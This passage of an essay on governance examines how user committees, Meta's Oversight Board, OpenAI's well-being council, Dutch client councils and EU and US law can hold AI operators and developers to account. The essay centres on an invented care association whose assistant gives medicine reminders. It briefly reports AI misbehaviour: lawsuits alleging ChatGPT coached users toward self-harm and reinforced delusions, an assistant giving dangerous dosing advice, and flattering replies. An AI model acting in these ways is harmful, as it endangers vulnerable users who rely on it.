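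Reviewing a change afterwards has two weaknesses. An operator could call every change urgent, so the committee should count how often the operator does this and how many of those cases involved a risk of serious harm. The review also comes too late if nobody can undo the change. Suppliers keep the right to retire a model early for safety reasons, which Microsoft calls an "emergency retirement". OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases in an earlier edition of its *Deprecations* policy, but the later edition omits that sentence. Where possible, the developer should switch the old version off for users but keep it available for tests until the review is over.

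The emergency rule should permit only the changes the danger requires. If the assistant gives dangerous advice about tablets, the association could block all questions about doses that evening and give out the duty nurse's number. It would have no reason to switch off the bereaved client's evening conversations or install a new personality that weekend.

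## What would make companies and care organisations answer to a committee

Suppose the committee's inquiry into the conflicting tablet times finds that outdated notes affected 15 clients. The committee asks the association to compare every medicine note with the nurses' records once a week. The association's manager thanks the members and changes nothing. Whether she can ignore the request without consequences depends on what the committee can do next.

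Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described this kind of relationship in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). One party, the actor, has to explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the tablets case, the association would explain why the notes were out of date, members would ask how many other clients had the same problem, and the committee would say whether it accepted the explanation. The manager has gone through all of that without facing any consequences.

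Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. It would probably worry a care association, which has to recruit staff and keep its contract with the town, but a developer with customers all over the world might never hear about an article in the local newspaper. Bovens also describes "diagonal" accountability, in which bodies such as ombudsmen and auditors have little power to enforce their findings but report to someone who has more. The committee could send its reports to the town that pays for the clients' care. This needs no new law, but someone at the town hall has to read the reports.

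### A scale of powers

A committee could have any of these six powers, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Use in the care association | A body that has it |
|---|---|---|
| To comment | Suggest weekly checks of medicine notes | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI |
| To be informed | Hear about a new model before clients do | EVE Online's player council |
| To receive a reasoned reply | Make the association explain a refusal in writing | Meta's Oversight Board, for its policy recommendations |
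| To delay | Hold back a new model for a month while members test it | Dutch works councils, on major company decisions |
| To consent | Block a new medicines policy unless the committee or an arbiter agrees | Dutch client councils in care |
| To go to an arbiter, regulator or court | Ask an outsider to order the weekly checks | Dutch client councils, in some disputes |

A weaker power can be more useful to a committee than a stronger one. Without information, a committee with a right of consent would not know what it was agreeing to. When the developer replaces a model, a month's delay might be more useful than a veto, since members mostly need time to run their tests. Dutch works councils have such a delay. An employer that departs from the council's advice on a major decision must normally wait a month before acting, and the council can go to court during that month.

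Patients on the boards of American health centres have more power than anything in the table, yet larger patient majorities seem to have changed services very little. Formal power seems to make little difference unless members also have information, confidence and control of the agenda.

### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted some of them about parental controls, and their comments influenced which controls it built first and the tone of its messages to parents.

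OpenAI adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." That fairly describes how an advisory body works, but in Bovens's terms it identifies an actor without a forum to which the actor must answer. The council can ask questions, but OpenAI does not promise to publish them or its answers.

The council's first publicly known conflict with the company concerned erotic chat. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that council members unanimously opposed the plans when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026. They argued that AI-generated erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring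 to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI continued the work. In early March the company postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. In early September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

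OpenAI ended up roughly where the council wanted it, at least for now, but it is much harder to say whether the council was responsible. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributes the pressure to employees, who questioned whether the product suited OpenAI's mission, and to investors, who saw more risk to its reputation than commercial benefit. It does not mention the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions the council's opposition as part of the background. The age checks had also at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate could have let through about 12 million.

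The council may have given worried employees and investors a good argument. But it had no way to make OpenAI wait, and users learned of its opinion from a newspaper. If OpenAI revived the plan, the published arrangement would not require it to ask the council again.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. The Board has 20 members with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Users do not elect them. Most users can take part only by asking the Board to review a decision about a post, once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, or by commenting on a case, which members of the public can also do.

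The Board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. Its recommendations on Meta's general rules are not binding, but Meta has promised to answer them publicly.

The weaker power, making recommendations, has probably affected more people. The Board has issued a little over 200 decisions, while in February 2024 alone Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hateful conduct. The Board can review only a tiny fraction of such appeals individually. But on its recommendation, Meta had added an option for people to explain the context of a post when they appeal, for instance that they were quoting a slur to condemn it, and 80% of the people who appealed that month used the option. These figures appear in the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. A committee that reviewed three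 cases a month from an AI assistant with 10,000 conversations a week would also need its cases to lead to general changes.

It is less clear how often Meta complies. According to the Board's five-year report, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, while the Oversight Board's homepage, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), lists 60% of more than 250 as implemented or in progress. The two counts may date from different times. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) gives roughly 75% implemented "either whole or in part", which is looser than full implementation. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Board. Even an exact percentage would be of limited use, because it would count a clearer notification the same as a rewritten policy on hate speech.

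Meta's changes to that policy show how it acts when it disagrees with the Board. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without saying whether it had examined their effect on human rights. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that the changes surprised the Board.

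The Board made four recommendations about the new rules, and Meta committed to none of them. Meta said it was "assessing feasibility" of several, including one that would have let users name someone to report bullying for them, which would have suited many vulnerable users. This technically kept Meta's promise to respond. The care association could give a similarly noncommittal reply about the medicine notes, so a right to a reasoned reply should come with a deadline for a yes or a no.

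### Money for the Board

A user committee can learn most from how the Board is funded. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust and cannot take back money it has committed if it dislikes a decision. Members serve fixed terms. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs say that Facebook could not fire them over decisions it disliked.

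A trust protects the money already in it, but Meta still decides whether to put in more. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* relayed a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had cut the Board's budget and told members it might stop funding them after 2028. The following month, Meta committed another $13 million to fund the Board through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In 2024 it had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Meta has also agreed to keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations, according to Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

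There is no evidence that the uncertainty has softened the Board's decisions, and in September 2026 it was still publicly demanding that Meta do more about hateful deepfakes. But its members have reason to want Meta's goodwill, or another source of money, because the Board may close in two years.

### The Board's bid to oversee AI companies

AI companies could be that other source. In July 2026 the Board published its first study of large language models, in which it asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for critical flyers and poems about governments. The models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. The same month, Yoshino and Lemos set out what an oversight body for AI companies would need, including:

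- irrevocable funding
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- published decisions with reasons
- a public response from the company to everything the body issues, whether binding or not.

They compared this list with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees now make up a majority of the company's board. They called the trust innovative but objected that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders can override it in ways few people understand. They also observed that Anthropic's published constitution for its model, Claude, has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

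On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). In it, the Board argues that an oversight body needs diverse members, cannot work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees, according to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026).

The Oversight Board's bid to work with companies other than Meta has made little progress so far. Bell (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that no other company has publicly shown interest and that the Board has no formal means of influencing AI firms. Meta has also declined to let the Board pursue its plans to work with other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

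Critics doubt that the model is worth copying. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with real independence, useful disclosures and meaningful reforms but, as her title suggests, does not think it has delivered the legitimacy it promised. Platformer's *Oversight Board* concludes that after five years "few are satisfied with the result". The Board concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) examined the proposal in a discussion for the law and security publication Lawfare, asking, among other things, what a body that takes only selected cases can provide.

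Defenders can answer that the alternative in most AI companies is an internal committee. Just Security, a legal publication, points to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. A body that publishes its reasoning and sometimes wins is considerably better than that, but it would still differ from a user review board. Yoshino and Lemos want overseers who are "independent and representative", meaning people from different regions and cultures, but they do not propose that users choose them. A group of 20 experts from around the world might include nobody who has ever depended on an assistant for reminders to take tablets.

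### Consent rights in Dutch care

Clients of Dutch care institutions have stronger rights than Meta's users because their rights are set by law. The Wmcz 2018, the act on client participation in care institutions, replaced a 1996 law in July 2020. It requires most care institutions above a small size to have a client council that can reasonably be considered representative of clients, and to pay the council's necessary costs.

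The institution must ask for the council's advice on matters such as mergers, important changes to the organisation, and the budget. If it departs from that advice, it must explain why in writing. It needs the council's consent for other decisions, including those on its general policy on quality, safety and hygiene, its complaints procedure, food, recreation, and rules that apply to clients. The council can also give unsolicited advice.

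If the council refuses consent, the institution may go to a committee of three arbiters. Each side nominates one, and those two choose the third. The arbiters may allow the decision only if the council's refusal was unreasonable or if weighty organisational, economic or social reasons require it. If the institution goes ahead without consent or the arbiters' permission, the council can void the decision by objecting in writing within the time limit. If the council suspects mismanagement, it can ask a specialised chamber of the Amsterdam appeal court to order an investigation.

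This combination addresses a common worry about consent rights, that a small group could block a sensible decision for ever. A council can refuse consent, but it must be able to defend its refusal to people it had only a part in choosing.

The act does not mention AI. Introducing an assistant that reminds clients to take their tablets would probably require consent, because it affects the safety of their care. If the association also planned to replace some of the home helpers' visits, it would probably have to ask for advice on the organisational change. But it could argue that it had only bought a product and left its general policy alone, and the arbiters would have to settle that. Rewording the evening reminders would almost certainly be too minor to require consent.

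The gap is bigger when the developer makes the change. If the developer retires a model, the association has made no decision that the council could block. The council would have to deal with this earlier, by agreeing to the assistant only if the association promises notice of new models and time to test them.

The act would also cover only some associations like the invented one. It applies to nursing and long-term care under the national insurance schemes. Household help that a town pays for falls under separate social support law, which lets the town decide much of the detail of how clients participate.

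The evidence on how councils use such rights is not encouraging. *Legal rights of client councils and their role in policy of long-term care organisations* (Zuidgeest, Luijkx and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 1,540 councils in Dutch nursing and residential homes, of which 524 replied. Between 31% and 46% said they exercised their right to be consulted on subjects such as finances and the annual report. Only 18% to 36% believed they had a right of consent on food, complaints, activities and similar matters, although the law gave them one. Only about a quarter of council members were clients. The researchers concluded that the councils played a rather passive role.

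The survey describes councils under the old law, so it cannot show whether the stronger rights of 2018 made them more active. Nearly two-thirds of the councils also did not answer. But many of these councils did not know they had a legal power, which suggests that the care association's committee should spend part of its first meeting reading its own rules.

### What European law gives users of AI

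The EU's AI Act does not require operators or developers to set up a user body. It gives people some individual rights and imposes duties on operators of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and essential services.

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most systems on the act's list of high-risk uses. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The preamble suggests that these organisations could involve representatives of the affected groups "where appropriate", but it is not binding, so they can complete the assessment without talking to any users.

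Employees have a firmer right, because an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. This is only a right to be informed, but the duty is owed to identifiable representatives, and national law may add more, such as German works councils' right to an outside expert. The association's home helpers could therefore have a better claim to be told about a system that schedules their visits than the clients have to be told about one that talks to them every day.

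These duties have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Two individual rights could help a client. Anyone with reason to think someone has broken the AI Act may complain to a supervisory authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not give the complainant a particular result. Someone harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system may ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

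The explanation right would probably not help most of the association's clients, because their assistant explains the housing allowance but the town decides who receives it. That would change if the town used the assistant to assess applications. Medicine reminders could make the assistant a medical device, depending on what its maker intends it to do. For an ordinary assistant, the act mainly requires the provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but a client with early dementia may forget this by the next morning.

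Data protection law may be more useful to a committee at present. An operator must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and "where appropriate" it must seek the views of those people or their representatives. An assistant that keeps notes on the health of 2,000 vulnerable clients would very probably need an assessment. The committee could ask the association to consult it as the clients' representative. The association could refuse, but it would have to explain why asking clients was not appropriate.

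### Who can compel a developer

The association is better placed than its clients to use the law against the developer. If it offers the assistant under its own name, it may count as a "downstream provider" under the AI Act, a business that builds a system on somebody else's model. Downstream providers can complain to the EU's AI Office if they believe the developer of a general-purpose model has broken the act. A committee could draft such a complaint and ask the association to file it. But the act does not generally require developers to build models that never flatter, so the complaint would need to identify an actual breach.

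Courts offer other routes. Consumer organisations that meet certain conditions can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. A revised EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and includes medically recognised psychological harm, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These routes help people after they have suffered harm and are poorly suited to smaller changes, such as getting a reminder rewritten.

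European users of Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have a cheaper option. They can appeal to Appeals Centre Europe, which Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* describes as a certified out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act. Platforms have to engage with such bodies but are not bound by their rulings. A similar body for AI assistants could give a committee somewhere to appeal when the operator and the developer blame each other.

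### American chatbot laws

The best-known state laws in the United States also rely on duties to individual users. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, and remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report annually how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires similar crisis procedures and regular reminders that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general enforces it.

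Neither law requires a committee of users. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups, doesn't include one either. The bill treats chatbots as products and would make their makers liable when the chatbots injure people. It would also limit the use of chat logs and stop chatbots from claiming that they can give qualified medical or legal advice.

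American law has more force once something has gone badly wrong. The attorneys general of eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others and reinforced delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). An attorney general can demand documents and ask a court to order changes, powers that nine care clients do not have. A committee that keeps good records of incident reports might be a useful witness in such a case.

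These laws do part of what a committee would do, and they carry penalties. They set minimum standards for suicide risk and disclosure, which legislators could foresee, but legislators won't write rules on whether the evening reminders are patronising.

### Rules the association could adopt itself

No AI law requires the committee, so its powers would mostly come from a promise by the association. A promise in a press release is easy to drop, so the association could write the powers into its statutes and client contracts, and name an outside arbiter for disputes.

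The committee's powers could vary by subject. The association could have to accept or refuse any request in writing within 30 days. It could give the committee 45 days to test a new model before clients use it, except in an emergency. Requiring the committee's consent makes most sense for changes that take something away from clients or expose their private information, such as letting relatives read conversations, widening the use of saved notes or ending the option to speak to a nurse.

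A committee that 220 of 2,000 clients elected has a weak mandate for giving orders. A veto needs somewhat less of a mandate because it mostly preserves what clients already have, but it can still hurt people. If members refuse to let relatives receive alerts, a client who wanted their relatives to receive them loses out. The arbiter should be able to override the refusal, as in the Dutch system, and in this case it would be better to let each client choose.

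The same promise should bind the developer as far as the association can arrange it. The association cannot give the committee more power over the model than it has itself, but it can commit to passing on the committee's questions within a week, publishing the developer's replies, and considering them before it renews the contract. A small customer's decision about renewal may be the only consequence the developer notices.

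### What an independent committee would cost

An independent committee needs money that the association cannot withhold after an unwelcome report. At assumed rates, a year might cost:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | 36 hours a month at €20 | €8,640 |
| Technical expert | 10 days at €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Part-time coordinator | 48 days at €300 | €14,400 |
| Two outside readers of conversations | 20 hours a month in total at €40 | €9,600 |
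| Total | | €42,640 |

That is about €21 per client. Many associations can afford it, but at €20 an hour the same money would cover about 2,100 hours of home helpers' wages. Members should be willing to defend that choice to clients who would rather have the hours.

The association could pay into an account controlled by someone else, such as a foundation or the town. Meta's trust shows the weakness of a single payment with an end date. If the association instead added a year's money every January and the account always held two years' worth, then after the association refused to pay, the committee would have at least two years to publish the refusal and find another source.

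Members should receive a fixed sum for their term, whatever they conclude. Otherwise a client on a low income may be reluctant to offend the organisation that pays her. The coordinator's independence matters too, because she will draft the agenda and the minutes. If she is on loan from the association and hopes to return there, she will still depend on it, even though the committee's budget is independent.

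### The committee's own accountability

Bovens's questions also apply to the committee. It asks the association to explain itself, and clients may ask the same of the committee.

Publishing the committee's minutes would do much to make the association answer to it. The minutes should record what the committee asked for, how members voted, when the association replied and what it then did. A client could see that her representative voted to accept a two-month delay in fixing the medicine notes, and ask the representative why. A large-print version or a telephone recording would reach more clients than a web page.

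Recall, a vote to remove a member before her term ends, fits badly with proportional elections. Suppose 23 deaf clients elect one of the nine members, and she annoys everyone else by insisting on text versions of every spoken reminder. If a simple majority of the 220 voters could remove her, the other 197 could take away the seat that the voting system was meant to protect. The association couldn't limit the recall vote to the people who elected her, because the ballot is secret. It could instead allow clients to call an early election for all nine seats, and leave the removal of individual members to the outside arbiter. The arbiter would need a stated reason, such as breaking a confidence or taking money from the developer, and disagreement with the manager should not count as one.

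Members will have to keep some secrets, as EVE's council members do. A confidentiality agreement should protect clients and security, and its restrictions on anything else should have an end date. It should never stop members from saying that they asked a question and received no answer, telling voters how they voted, or going to a regulator. The developer will probably ask for a broader agreement to protect its commercial secrets. The committee could have its expert look at that material and tell members only what it means for clients.

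### Approval the committee never gave

A committee can do harm if the association uses it to reassure people. The words "overseen by our elected client committee" in a brochure may persuade a worried daughter that somebody has checked the assistant's advice about medication, even though the association refused the committee's request for that check.

Companies already benefit from this kind of association. On 19 March 2026, Turner (2026) praised the Board on Meta's behalf in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, calling it "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". Two weeks later, it was reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying for the Board. A company may value a body and still decide that it costs too much, but readers of Meta's praise would have had no reason to expect that it might withdraw funding.

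The committee could limit the risk by controlling how the association uses the committee's name. Whenever the association mentions the committee in public, it might have to include a short statement that members write and update, listing what they have reviewed, what they have not and which requests the association has refused. Having to print "We have not tested the advice on medicines" in a brochure would be awkward for the association and would give the manager a reason to arrange the test.

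Members also need to decide in advance when they would stop taking part. Amsterdam's Participation Council withdrew after the city went ahead against its advice, and lost its influence over what followed. Staying can also do harm, because each further meeting helps the operator claim that it consults its users. The committee could adopt a rule that if the association misses three reply deadlines in a year, members suspend their ordinary work and write to every client, the town and the developer to explain why. They would still take urgent reports, since the client with the two tablet times should not have to wait for the dispute to end.
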